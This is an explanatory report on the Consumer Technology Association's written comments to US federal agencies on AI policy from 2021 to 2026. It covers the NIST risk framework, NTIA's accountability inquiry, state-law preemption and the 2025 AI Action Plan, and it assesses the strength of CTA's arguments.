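# What the Consumer Technology Association has asked US federal agencies to do about AI

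## Who is the Consumer Technology Association, and what are these comments?

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is a US trade association for companies that make, sell or build on consumer technology. It owns and runs CES, the trade show held in Las Vegas each January. Since September 2021, CTA has sent federal agencies written comments on artificial intelligence policy. In them it has argued for voluntary frameworks, rules that vary with the risk of each use, one national law in place of many state laws, and legal protection for companies that follow recognized standards. Most went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

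### Members, CES and standards

CTA describes itself as North America's largest technology trade association. In its July 2026 comments to the FTC, it reported more than 1,200 member companies, 80 percent of them startups and small businesses. It had reported more than 1,300 members in its 2024 comments to the Justice Department. Members include manufacturers, distributors, developers, retailers and integrators, according to CTA's March 2025 comments to OSTP. Some build large AI models, and CTA says nearly all now use AI somewhere in their business.

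These are CTA's own figures, and the 80 percent is a share of companies, not of revenue or dues. CTA often argues on behalf of small firms that cannot afford to track fifty sets of state rules, but the count does not show how much say those firms have in CTA's positions. The examples CTA chose of its members' AI work in March 2025 came from large companies: a Google project on the disease ALS and a Microsoft research lab.

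CES gives CTA unusual access to officials. The January 2026 show drew more than 148,000 attendees, more than 4,100 exhibitors and hundreds of government officials, according to CTA's statement to a House subcommittee that month. CTA also publishes market research and manages stock indexes for AI-focused exchange-traded funds, according to its leaflet *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*.

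CTA is less well known for its work on technical standards, the published documents that let different companies build or measure something in the same way. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that oversees standards work in the US, accredits CTA as a standards developer. In its March 2026 comments to NIST, CTA said this work began in 1924 and has more than 1,100 active participants. In a slide deck, *Enabling Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Brainstorming Session*, CTA senior director Kerri Haresign put the number of standards at more than 130. One covers how much power televisions use. Several cover AI, including ANSI/CTA-2096, a set of guidelines for developing trustworthy AI systems, and others on health care data, bias and the security of machine learning.

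CTA lobbies agencies to rely on industry standards, and it also writes such standards. In *Comments on RFI* (2021), its first filing to NIST on AI risk, CTA asked the agency to consider "incorporating, or relying upon" several standards, listing its own CTA-2096 first. CTA-2096 was still in development then; the edition CTA cites in later filings dates from November 2021. In March 2025 CTA again recommended CTA-2096, this time to the White House, alongside standards from the international bodies ISO and IEEE. In its May 2025 comments on federal AI research, CTA named two of its own standards as examples and urged the administration to use such documents as models for AI governance.

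There is nothing irregular in this. A 1995 law, which CTA cited to the Justice Department, requires federal agencies to use industry standards in carrying out policy, and CTA's standards have figured in government programs before. Haresign gives the example of the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected devices, for which three draft CTA standards were candidates. It also counts in CTA's favor that, when asking for legal protection for companies that follow a standard, it named NIST's framework and an ISO standard as examples, not its own standards. Still, when a CTA filing refers to "industry standards," readers should know that CTA publishes some of them.

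### What a comment is and what it can achieve

A comment, or filing, is a written answer to an agency's public call for views. In a typical case, NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on April 13. The request listed questions about audits, assessments and other ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy. Anyone could upload an answer until June 12, the day CTA filed, and NTIA promised to draw on the answers in drafting a report.

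Agencies often issue such calls before proposing any rule, and some agencies have no power to make rules. In a formal rulemaking, an agency must consider significant comments and respond to them. That duty did not apply to the calls CTA answered, which were requests for information, draft guidance, a workshop and a proposed policy statement.

CTA was also one of many commenters. NTIA (2023) received roughly 1,447 comments on AI accountability. In February 2025, OSTP asked what should go into President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses. NITRD is the federal program for computing research, and its coordination office ran the inquiry with OSTP. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Business Roundtable among the respondents.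 CTIA (2025), the wireless industry's association and a separate body from CTA, also responded.

With numbers like these, it is hard to trace a passage in a final document to one filer. The best evidence of what a CTA comment can do comes from the drafting of NIST's framework, where CTA commented at several stages. *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (April 2022) notes that the first full draft included many of CTA's earlier suggestions and gives three examples: safety as one of the risks to evaluate, input from a wide range of people, and ways for users to give feedback. This shows that CTA and NIST agreed, but not that CTA caused the changes, since other commenters could easily have asked for the same things.

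NIST took longer to meet other requests. CTA had also asked for advice on how to retire an AI system safely. The second draft didn't cover this, so CTA repeated the request in its September 2022 comments on that draft.

Comments may also improve an agency's reasoning. In *FTC's AI Policy Statement No Substitute for Rulemaking*, the technology policy group TechFreedom argues that public comments can supply some of the dissent that a one-party FTC lacks. Congress meant the FTC to have five commissioners, not all from the President's party.

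CTA has other ways to reach the same officials. It writes to members of Congress and submits statements for hearings. In July 2025, shortly after the White House released the AI Action Plan, CTA hosted a public conversation with OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, at its Capitol Hill venue, which it describes in *CTA Spotlights White House AI Action Plan at Innovation House Event* (2025). If a policy later matches a CTA request, the filing may be only part of the reason.

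### What the four agencies can do

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance. Its AI guidance is voluntary, and the agency cannot fine a company for ignoring it. In its February 2024 comments to NIST, CTA argued that because the agency would be writing guidelines and not rules, it should avoid general statements that regulators in different industries might apply in different ways. This worry is fair, because voluntary guidance can become mandatory in effect once others refer to it. In its October 2025 comments to the White House on regulatory reform, CTA said that state bills increasingly treated NIST's framework as a baseline.

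NTIA belongs to the same department and is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. Its 2023 inquiry was to end in a report with recommendations. These would not bind companies, but Congress or another agency could turn them into law, so CTA had reason to make its case early.

OSTP is a White House office that helps set the administration's policy on science and technology. It exerts its influence mostly through other agencies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not itself bind those agencies, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains in *AI in every home*, but the three executive orders the White House released with it do, within the limits of presidential power.

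Of the four agencies, only the FTC enforces the law against companies. Its main tool here is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that an executive order had directed the FTC to address the subject. A policy statement explains how the agency reads the statute. Unlike a rule, it creates no new duty, but a company that disregards it runs a higher risk of an enforcement case.

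### Terms that recur in the filings

CTA mentions the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) more than any other document. NIST published it in January 2023, and companies can adopt all, part or none of it. It groups AI risk work under four headings: map (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure (assess those risks), manage (act on them) and govern (decide who in the organization is responsible, and under what policies). In a letter to CTA about the framework, two senators called it voluntary, flexible and evidence-based (U.S. Senate letter, 2023).

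Risk-based rules impose stricter requirements on uses of AI that could do more harm. CTA's standard example of low risk is software that recommends music. Its high-risk examples have included police uses and systems that affect housing, health care, employment or credit. Under a risk-based law, the music service might face no new requirements, while a lender would have to test its system and document the results.

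A developer builds an AI system and a deployer puts it to use, but more than two companies can be involved. CTA gave the FTC the example of one company that develops a language model, a second that builds it into a customer service chatbot, and a third that buys the chatbot and adapts it for its own customers. The distinction matters because the companies know different things. CTA pointed out to NIST in April 2022 that a buyer may have no information about the data the developer used in training. Without that information, the buyer cannot easily judge whether the system is accurate or biased. CTA has also said that retailers may fall between developer and deployer, depending on the case.

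Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one. The FTC relies on implied preemption. In its view, a state law that forced an AI company to deceive consumers would conflict with the purpose of Section 5, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law, and TechFreedom (2026) stresses that state consumer protection laws have long applied alongside it except where the two cannot both apply. CTA wants Congress to preempt state AI laws expressly.

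A safe harbor is legal protection for a company that has met a stated condition, such as following a recognized standard. The AI RMF doesn't provide one. CTA acknowledged this in its June 2023 letter to the same senators, but argued that following the framework should count as evidence of good faith. States have tried different versions. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, gave companies that complied with the AI RMF an affirmative defense, which a company must raise and prove itself after being accused. A 2025 Virginia bill would have gone further by presuming that AI systems in line with the framework complied with the law.

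### The main filings

The table below covers CTA's main filings to the four agencies and one to the Justice Department. It leaves out narrower filings, such as CTA's comments to the Copyright Office and *CTA Comments on FDA Proposed AI Guidance Documents* (2025), which concerns medical devices and drugs.

| Date | Agency | Occasion | Central request |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2021 | NIST | Call for views before drafting the AI RMF | Keep it voluntary and risk-based; draw on existing standards |
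| April 29, 2022 | NIST | First draft of the AI RMF | Separate the tasks of developers from those of users |
| September 29, 2022 | NIST | Second draft and its companion Playbook | Weigh benefits against risks in the text; divide responsibilities more clearly |
| June 12, 2023 | NTIA | Request for comment on AI accountability | Give the AI RMF time before recommending new rules |
| February 2, 2024 | NIST | Its tasks under President Biden's AI order | Keep the new guidance on generative AI voluntary |
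| July 15, 2024 | Justice Department | Workshop on competition in AI | One national approach; support for industry standards |
| March 2025 | OSTP | AI Action Plan | Preempt conflicting state laws; create a safe harbor |
| May 29, 2025 | OSTP | Federal plan for AI research | Remove barriers to private research; use voluntary standards |
| October 27, 2025 | OSTP | Regulatory reform | Revise the AI RMF; preempt state laws; clarify liability |
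| March 9, 2026 | NIST | Security of AI agents | Build on the AI RMF; avoid prescriptive technical guidance |
| July 31, 2026 | FTC | Proposed policy statement on AI accuracy | Narrow the statement; protect good-faith safety choices; call on Congress to preempt state laws |

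## Why did CTA want voluntary frameworks before new rules?

CTA gave much the same reasons in its filings from 2021 to 2024. It said that AI was changing quickly, that some uses were far riskier than others, that existing laws already applied to AI, and that detailed mandates would burden small companies most. CTA first made these arguments to NIST, which had already chosen to write voluntary guidance. In 2023 it made them to NTIA, which was considering whether to recommend binding rules and heard from many people who wanted them.

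### What CTA wanted in the AI RMF

In its September 2021 comments, CTA supported NIST's proposal to make the framework adaptable, risk-based, focused on outcomes, voluntary and non-prescriptive. CTA argued that a framework has a lasting effect only if companies accept it, and that they would accept one that was flexible and left them an economic reason to innovate. It said a compliance process with ten or more steps might make sense for a medical system, but not for every use of AI.

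CTA also told NIST that the framework "should not form the basis for adopting strict new regulatory obligations," arguing that costly mandates would hurt small and medium businesses in particular. But it also asked NIST to explain how policymakers should put the framework into statute or regulation and to propose relief for smaller firms, so it evidently expected some legislators to borrow from the framework regardless of what NIST intended.

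CTA wanted a voluntary framework to describe concrete risks and remedies that a software engineer could use, including a list of common failures. Developers would ask themselves, for example, whether their data might become outdated or whether users might trust the system too much. CTA also recommended tools that explain a system's output, more varied training data and monitoring after launch. It recommended testing with diverse groups too, but the supporting footnote contains only a drafting note that "DWT" would provide citations.

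CTA's requests became more specific after NIST published drafts, and several would have made the framework more demanding. In its April 2022 comments, CTA asked NIST to adopt impact assessments, structured reviews of the harm a system could do. It also proposed low, medium and high risk categories, each with matching safeguards, because the draft left companies to work these out alone. Finally, it asked how a company would show regulators that it had carried out the framework's Govern tasks. The framework had no legal force, but the question made sense if regulators were likely to consult it.

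In both 2022 filings, CTA asked NIST to separate the duties of developers from those of the companies that buy their systems. In its September comments, it also said developers should document a system's limitations and let buyers adjust the system with their own data. This would have meant more work for CTA members that develop AI systems, but it would have given members that buy them better information.

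The Consumer Technology Association (2023) assessed the final framework in a June letter to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. The table compares CTA's main requests with the result.

| CTA's request | When | Result in the final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the retirement of AI systems | April and September 2022 | NIST added this to the Govern tasks |
| Acknowledge that aims such as accuracy, explainability and low bias can conflict | April 2022 | NIST discusses such tradeoffs |
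| Weigh benefits against risks in the framework itself | April and September 2022 | NIST did so, by CTA's account |
| State that a risk nobody can measure is not therefore high | April and September 2022 | NIST wrote that it is not necessarily high or low |
| Define risk categories, with safeguards for each | April 2022 | NIST left organizations to set their own risk tolerance |
| Replace the term "accuracy" | April 2022 | NIST kept the term |
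| Direct developers to tell buyers about a system's limitations | April and September 2022 | Still missing from the companion Playbook, by CTA's account |

CTA worried that a company might halt a harmless project because it couldn't measure the risk. NIST went further than CTA had asked by also warning against treating a risk as small because nobody has measured it.

CTA's complaint about the Playbook is less certain, because in June 2023 CTA repeated almost word for word what it had written about the second draft nine months earlier.

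### Generative AI and President Biden's order

In an executive order of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF covering generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In its February 2024 response, CTA asked NIST to keep the companion voluntary and to avoid even an implicit mandate. It also wanted the companion to build on the AI RMF and match international standards, so that companies selling abroad would not face conflicting guidance.

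CTA distinguished generative AI risks that come from what people put into a model, such as confidential information or prompts designed to trick it, from those that come from what it produces, such as false, defamatory or infringing material. It argued that how serious these risks are depends on how the AI is used, and contrasted self-driving cars with software that writes shopping lists. It suggested that NIST identify high-risk uses in particular industries and develop a test with several factors for judging other uses.

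CTA was open to some kinds of testing. It said NIST guidance on checking models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons would be useful. It also saw a consensus that high-risk systems should be red-teamed before release, meaning that testers deliberately attack them or try to make them misbehave. CTA wanted the testers to be qualified experts who worked independently of the team building the product, though they could be employees of the same company. It opposed rigid checklists and detailed reports on each test.

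CTA still wanted companies to act under a voluntary approach. Its proposed national policy called on all companies developing AI to adopt the AI RMF. CTA added in a footnote that the policy would require some end users to reduce the risks of high-risk applications. But it opposed NIST guidance that worked as a mandate.

NIST published the generative AI companion in July 2024 and kept it voluntary.

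### The case CTA made to NTIA

CTA filed its comments on AI accountability less than five months after NIST released the final AI RMF. Eight days later, it attached the full text of those comments to its letter to the senators.

CTA mainly wanted companies to have time to put the AI RMF into practice before NTIA or any other agency recommended prescriptive rules. It argued that a vision system reading stop signs for a car poses very different risks from a generative tool that talks to people over the internet, so one rule would not suit both. It also cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in March 2021 had not recommended regulating AI technologies, partly because companies were developing them so fast.

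This argument has weaknesses. The commission published its report more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and fast development can also be a reason to act sooner. CTA gave no deadline and no measure of success, so NTIA could not tell when the voluntary approach had been adequately tested.

In question 1(e), NTIA asked whether accountability practices could have a meaningful effect "in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds." CTA replied that the question wrongly assumed that AI was not already subject to legal standards. For example, an employer that uses AI in hiring must already obey civil rights, privacy and unfair trade practices laws.

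CTA was right that these laws apply. But a law against discrimination does not necessarily require a company to test its software before using it, and victims may struggle to enforce the law afterward. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written after the agency read the comments, noted that people affected by an AI system may not know that one is involved. They may then fail to assert rights they already have.

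CTA also argued that the existing rules were already hard to follow. From California it gave four examples:

- a law against using undeclared bots to communicate with people
- draft rules on automated hiring systems that screen out protected groups
- draft privacy rules on automated decisions
- the attorney general's inquiry into racial and ethnic bias in health care algorithms

Only the first item on CTA's list was a law in force. CTA did describe the list as a mix of existing and proposed measures, but it is better evidence of growing interest in regulation than of a present burden.

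Colorado was a stronger example because its rules were final. They applied to companies that used automated profiling in decisions about matters such as loans, housing, insurance or jobs. These companies had to explain in plain language how they used profiling, say whether anyone had evaluated the system for fairness and accuracy, and tell people how to opt out. They could refuse an opt-out request if a human meaningfully considered the data and had authority to change the result. CTA liked this exception, saying it encouraged companies to adopt AI while keeping some human oversight.

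CTA used state law to argue both that existing law covers AI well, which would reduce the need for a new federal law, and that fifty states are producing conflicting rules, which would increase it. In 2023, CTA addressed this tension by saying that any new rules should fit with the old ones. Its later filings asked more directly for a single national law.

CTA wanted any new rules to include "express exclusions" for industries that already had federal regulators. It reasoned that agencies with specialist knowledge could better oversee fields such as health care and finance. But many of the federal documents it listed were not regulations. They included an action plan for medical software, guidance on disability law in hiring, a plan for automated vehicles and a request for information from financial regulators. Some of these explained binding statutes, but an exclusion based on the others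 could have left gaps in regulation.

CTA also warned that the goals of accountability can interfere with each other. For example, a very transparent system might expose private data or show bad actors how to manipulate it. Goodman reported similar concerns from Google DeepMind and Mastercard, and NTIA agreed that disclosure may conflict with privacy, security and intellectual property. These conflicts are a reason to choose carefully what to disclose and to whom, but they don't settle whether disclosure should be voluntary.

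The filing distinguished "human alternatives" from "human fallbacks." With an alternative, a person makes the decision instead of the AI system, while a fallback leaves most of the work to the system and lets a person review the result. CTA preferred fallbacks because they keep most of the system's efficiency. It added that returning decisions to people might bring back human bias, and cited research that algorithms can detect and reduce such bias. That research supports using well-designed systems, but a person turned down by a badly designed one may still want a human to decide.

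CTA accepted that audits can reduce harmful bias, but it objected to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to obtain outside audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. CTA said compliance would be extremely difficult, especially for smaller businesses, and that publishing the results could create security problems. It asked NTIA to let companies assess themselves instead. In 2024 it told NIST that rivals might also exploit published results. CTA took no separate position on certification, which it mentioned only when restating NTIA's question.

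CTA said any extra duties should cover high-risk decisions made "solely by automated means." Because of the word "solely," a bank could fall outside the rules if an employee approved each loan after reading an AI system's recommendation, even if the employee almost always followed it.

### What CTA's members reported

The senators had asked how CTA's members were using the AI RMF, so CTA surveyed its members. It replied that the "vast majority" of respondents knew the framework and already had some system for managing AI risk. More than half intended to use parts of the AI RMF. Respondents generally agreed that it suited their practices and would reduce risk, but only a few thought they could apply it easily. All respondents thought it needed improvement, a point CTA raised with the White House in 2025.

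The letter gives no sample size, response rate or exact percentages. Companies that already manage AI risk may have been more likely to answer. The results therefore can't show how common the practice was among CTA's members, let alone across the industry.

The responses also give limited support to CTA's claim to NTIA the week before that the AI RMF was "already driving an increase" in the use of risk management frameworks. Respondents may have had their own systems before NIST published anything, and many said it was too early to know how much of the AI RMF they would use. Still, more than half planned to use it, which is a respectable start for a framework only months old.

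### Commenters who wanted more

About 175 of the comments NTIA received came from organizations or their representatives. Goodman attributed 48 percent of these to industry, 37 percent to nonprofit advocacy groups and 15 percent to research organizations. Commenters that preferred voluntary measures included CTA, the Developers Alliance, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable.

Others doubted that companies would do enough without legal pressure. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, asked for mandatory audits and called self-certification insufficient. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that the AI RMF does not create adequate incentives for accountability because it is voluntary. IEEE, an engineers' association, saw a conflict of interest in letting developers certify their own software.

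Consumer Reports supported independent third-party testing and pointed out that what testers can check depends heavily on the information they can access. State attorneys general pressed for disclosure. CTA later told NIST that disclosure could be appropriate when chatbots deal with elections or public services, but might be unnecessary when they answer mundane questions.

The technology industry was divided. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. BSA, a trade association for software companies, supported requiring companies to conduct their own impact assessments for high-risk uses. It opposed making the assessments public, arguing that companies would then examine their systems less thoroughly. This was a better argument against publication than CTA's general objection to burden, and it applied even if the assessments were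 mandatory.

Groups also disagreed about the cost of audits. The Chamber of Commerce estimated that one audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group, which wanted mandatory measures for highly capable systems, considered the cost modest compared with that of developing AI. They could both be right, since a startup might be unable to afford an audit that a large developer could easily pay for. CTA's concern for small companies is therefore a better argument for limiting audits by risk or company size than for having none.

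### What NTIA decided

NTIA's March 2024 report cited CTA at least twice. One citation lists CTA among the many commenters who wanted accountability measures to increase with risk. The other lists it among those who thought voluntary commitments to audits or other independent evaluations would be enough. The second citation slightly overstates CTA's willingness, because on the page NTIA cited, CTA asked for time to use the AI RMF and did not offer to undergo audits.

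NTIA accepted several of CTA's points. It favored stricter treatment for riskier systems and saw a need for sector-specific knowledge. It thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems and acknowledged that licensing could protect large companies from new competitors. It also found that internal assessments were more mature than independent ones.

NTIA did not accept that voluntary measures and self-assessment were enough. It recommended that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk systems as needed, in some cases starting before release and continuing afterward. Goodman explained that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and often keep the results private. NTIA used "independent" to mean evaluators from outside the company, so the internal red teams CTA described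 to NIST would not have qualified.

NTIA also responded to the broader case for voluntary frameworks. Flexible guidance can help a company measure a risk without setting a limit on how much is acceptable, so the public can't assume that a company following it has made its system acceptably safe. NTIA concluded that setting and enforcing such limits would take separate legal requirements.

NTIA did not say exactly which systems would need an audit, or by when. It admitted that auditors lacked agreed standards and that too few people were qualified to do the work, and it recommended federal guidelines and funding to address both problems. These admissions support CTA's view that a broad audit mandate would have been premature in 2023, but they do not support its preference for leaving the matter to companies.

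Another recommendation could have affected CTA's members sooner. NTIA wanted the government to require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI practices, including risk management practices that federal agencies recognize. Following the AI RMF might then have become a condition of selling AI to the government, though companies could still have ignored it in their other business.

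## What did CTA ask the White House for in 2025, and what did it get?

In 2025, CTA asked the Trump White House for few new federal rules on AI and for a federal law that would override state AI rules. The White House was already cutting federal rules and later endorsed a single national standard. But Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026, so companies still had to follow state AI laws.

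### The March 2025 filing

CTA sent OSTP its ideas for the AI Action Plan on March 14, 2025, after Trump had rescinded President Biden's AI order. CTA called the Biden order misguided and asked for a reset.

CTA wanted any new regulation to address specific uses of AI according to their risk, not AI systems or models in general. For example, Congress might regulate software that screens loan applicants, whichever model it runs on, without regulating the model itself.

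CTA also wanted the government to consider regulation only when "absolutely necessary," and then only after a vigorous cost-benefit analysis. The government would first try self-regulation, industry standards and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. CTA said the first Trump administration had taken this approach, and cited a 2020 memorandum that told agencies not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard. Comparing costs and benefits is sensible, but an agency can often estimate the cost of complying with a rule on a new technology more easily than the harm the rule will prevent. CTA did not explain how to handle that uncertainty.

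As it had with NTIA, CTA asked for exemptions from new AI rules for businesses that already had sector-specific obligations, such as those in health care, finance and car manufacturing. It again noted that existing laws may cover AI in hiring. Together, these positions would leave little high-risk AI for new rules to cover, because CTA's usual examples of it include health care, credit and employment. The exemption would also apply to the whole business, so a bank might be exempt even for a use of AI that no banking rule covers.

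CTA made one exception to its preference for regulating how AI is used. For "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, it wanted research on measuring capabilities that matter for national security, followed by narrowly tailored requirements for models that have them. It didn't list the capabilities or the requirements, but this was still a concession, because the requirements would apply to a model however people used it.

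CTA also urged the administration to oppose foreign rules that require companies to test AI models before release, starting with Europe, where the EU was putting its AI Act into effect. CTA could hold both positions consistently if the US did the measuring, but it did not say whether an American requirement might include such a test.

In the rest of the filing, CTA asked for support for data centers and domestic chipmaking, more federal power to approve interstate transmission lines, and limits on state policies that single out data centers. It wanted the government to lower trade barriers through tariff negotiations and coordinate export controls with allies. It also asked the administration to establish that companies may train AI on publicly available copyrighted material unless the rights holder opts out.

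### CTA's own framework would require some things

CTA asked the White House to incorporate the principles of its National AI Policy and Regulatory Framework, which CTA announced in a September 13, 2023 press release, *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards*.

In the March 2025 filing, CTA described the framework as a way to give businesses flexibility. In its leaflet on AI policy, CTA wrote more bluntly that the framework "would require" developers and deployers to adopt governance frameworks with procedures under the AI RMF's four headings. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have additional obligations. Once Congress enacted the policy, it would expressly preempt all state and local AI regulations.

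Gary Shapiro, CTA's chief executive at the time, gave a similar account to a Senate forum that November. In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, Shapiro (2023) said the framework contained "generally applicable AI governance requirements" and divided responsibilities among developers, deployers and implementers (end users who build AI functions or outputs into their own work). The framework also included a safe harbor for certified companies.

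Under the framework, companies would accept a federal duty to manage AI risk, with some choice about how, in return for legal protection and freedom from state AI rules. This duty would be stricter than the AI RMF, which is voluntary. How much stricter would depend on which systems count as high-risk and what the penalties are, and the leaflet covers neither.

CTA has also praised legislation with binding duties. In a statement citing its own framework, it welcomed the risk-based approach of a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The bill's table of contents on GovInfo lists sections on risk assessment, certification and enforcement for "critical-impact" AI systems. CTA did not endorse every section, but it evidently didn't object to enforceable rules in themselves.

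CTA has been less consistent about small companies. In its statement on the Senate bill, it urged lawmakers to treat high-risk systems equally, regardless of size. *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* (2025) says that CTA's framework applies to organizations "of all shapes and sizes." Yet in March 2025 CTA asked the White House to consider a company's size, revenue, age and number of users before creating new obligations. One law could do both by setting the same goals for everyone and requiring less paperwork from small firms, but CTA did not say so explicitly.

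### One national law or many state laws?

CTA told the White House that legislators in 47 states had introduced 781 bills involving AI in the first 66 days of 2025. It argued that inconsistent and sometimes conflicting laws would raise compliance and litigation costs. It said startups and smaller firms would suffer most, because they lack the resources to follow each state's rules and would have to divert attention from their products.

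But most of these bills did not become law. According to *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership*, an article on CTA's response to a later executive order, states considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, or roughly one in twelve. That is still a lot of new laws for a ten-person company to read in a year.

CTA gave the White House no estimate of what state AI laws cost. In 2023, Shapiro had cited a think tank's estimate that without a federal privacy law, the economy would lose more than $1 trillion over ten years, including more than $200 billion for small businesses. That gives some idea of how expensive a patchwork of state laws could be, but many AI laws have nothing to do with privacy.

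The best argument for state laws is that Congress has not replaced them with anything, so blocking them now would remove people's existing protections with no guarantee of new ones. In June 2026, more than 130 organizations opposed a federal bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on similar grounds (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial*, 2026). They supported a national approach, but wanted Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." They also argued that protecting people from a new technology's harms earns the public trust it needs to succeed. CTA makes much the same point about trust, but in favor of national rules.

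The two sides disagree most directly about whether a federal law should be a floor to which states can add requirements. Shapiro rejected that idea for privacy in 2023, saying it would confuse consumers and developers. A floor leaves companies with many sets of rules, but it also lets states try out ideas that Congress may later want. CTA has benefited from this, citing Colorado's AI law and a Virginia bill as precedents when it asked the White House for a safe harbor.

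CTA's objection is most persuasive for rules on how companies build models. A developer usually offers the same model in every state and can't easily train fifty versions. The objection is weaker for rules on uses such as hiring and lending, where companies already deal with differing state laws.

### How the AI Action Plan compared

CTA lost a major fight over state AI laws shortly before the AI Action Plan came out. In a letter of June 24, 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) urged Senate leaders to keep a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws in that year's budget bill, saying it would give Congress space to establish a national framework. The moratorium might also have reduced the pressure on Congress to act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Engadget, *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*), and the bill became law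 without it on July 4 (Bracewell, *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*).

The White House released the Action Plan on July 23. The table compares the plan with CTA's main requests from March. The table draws on the text and summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, and, for infrastructure, on the news report *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*.

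| CTA's request in March 2025 | Result | What the White House did in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid burdensome federal rules | Adopted | Told agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI |
| Use regulatory sandboxes | Adopted | Recommended them, with support from agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration |
| Rely on industry standards | Partly adopted | Told NIST to bring companies and others together on national standards in fields such as health care and energy |
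| Build on the AI RMF | Partly adopted | Kept the framework but told NIST to remove three subjects from it |
| Study frontier models' national-security capabilities, then set narrow requirements | Partly adopted | Gave priority to evaluations and national security assessments |
| Give US businesses large government datasets for training | Partly adopted | Promised better datasets, mainly for science, and secure access to some restricted federal data |
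| Help companies build data centers, but drop a program of leasing federal land for them | Partly adopted | Proposed faster permits, but also offered federal land |
| Preempt conflicting state laws | Not adopted | Told agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |

The matches on deregulation are weak evidence of CTA's influence, because Trump had chosen that direction before CTA filed its comments. CTA praised him for it at the start of those comments.

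On state laws, the White House told agencies with discretionary AI funding to limit awards where a state's rules might make the funding less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. But it accepted that states could pass "prudent laws" as long as these did not hold back innovation too much. Linklaters' *White House's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan does not preempt state authority. A state could keep its AI law and risk losing some funding, and companies there would still have to obey it.

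In an article a week later, CTA wrote that the plan matched its own agenda on red tape, energy and public-private partnerships, and again called on Congress to pause state bills.

### The October 2025 filing

One of the plan's first recommendations was that OSTP ask the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP did so, and CTA answered on October 27.

CTA first asked the Trump administration to formally end the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI. CTA said the commitments' status was now ambiguous, and it was, since the companies had made them to the previous administration. The request was still odd for an association that prefers voluntary measures to regulation, and CTA did not propose new commitments to replace them.

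CTA also asked for a revision of the AI RMF to reflect Trump's priorities. It called this urgent because state bills increasingly cited the framework as a "de-facto baseline and regulatory anchor." In March, CTA had praised the framework as widely accepted and critically important, valued it because it was not binding, and linked it to an executive order from Trump's first term.

In October, CTA still wanted legal protection for companies that followed the AI RMF. But it objected to states using the framework as a baseline for regulation, though it had welcomed Colorado's and Virginia's use of it as a defense. These uses are hard to separate. If following the framework protects companies from liability, those that don't follow it face more legal risk, which makes the framework close to a requirement.

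Revising the framework would not solve this problem either, because a state could cite the revised version just as easily. The White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CTA proposed no technical changes of its own in October, and in March 2026 it was still asking NIST to build on the AI RMF. It is unclear whether NIST had completed the revision by December 2026.

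CTA now made a more specific request on state laws, asking OSTP to recommend federal preemption and "to formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws." By then it could point to state laws passed in 2025 on frontier models, automated decisions, employment tools and commercial chatbots. It also asked for a federal privacy law that would preempt state privacy laws and not let individuals sue.

CTA also changed its position on testing. In March, it opposed foreign requirements to test models before release. In October, it said the country where a company is based should carry out any mandatory test. This would spare American developers from repeating similar tests in several countries. But if the US required no test, other governments would have to accept American models that no government had tested. The US would also have to rely on China for mandatory tests of Chinese models, and it would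 be unlikely to accept that arrangement. The White House had already told NIST in the Action Plan to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, although it did not make this a condition of release.

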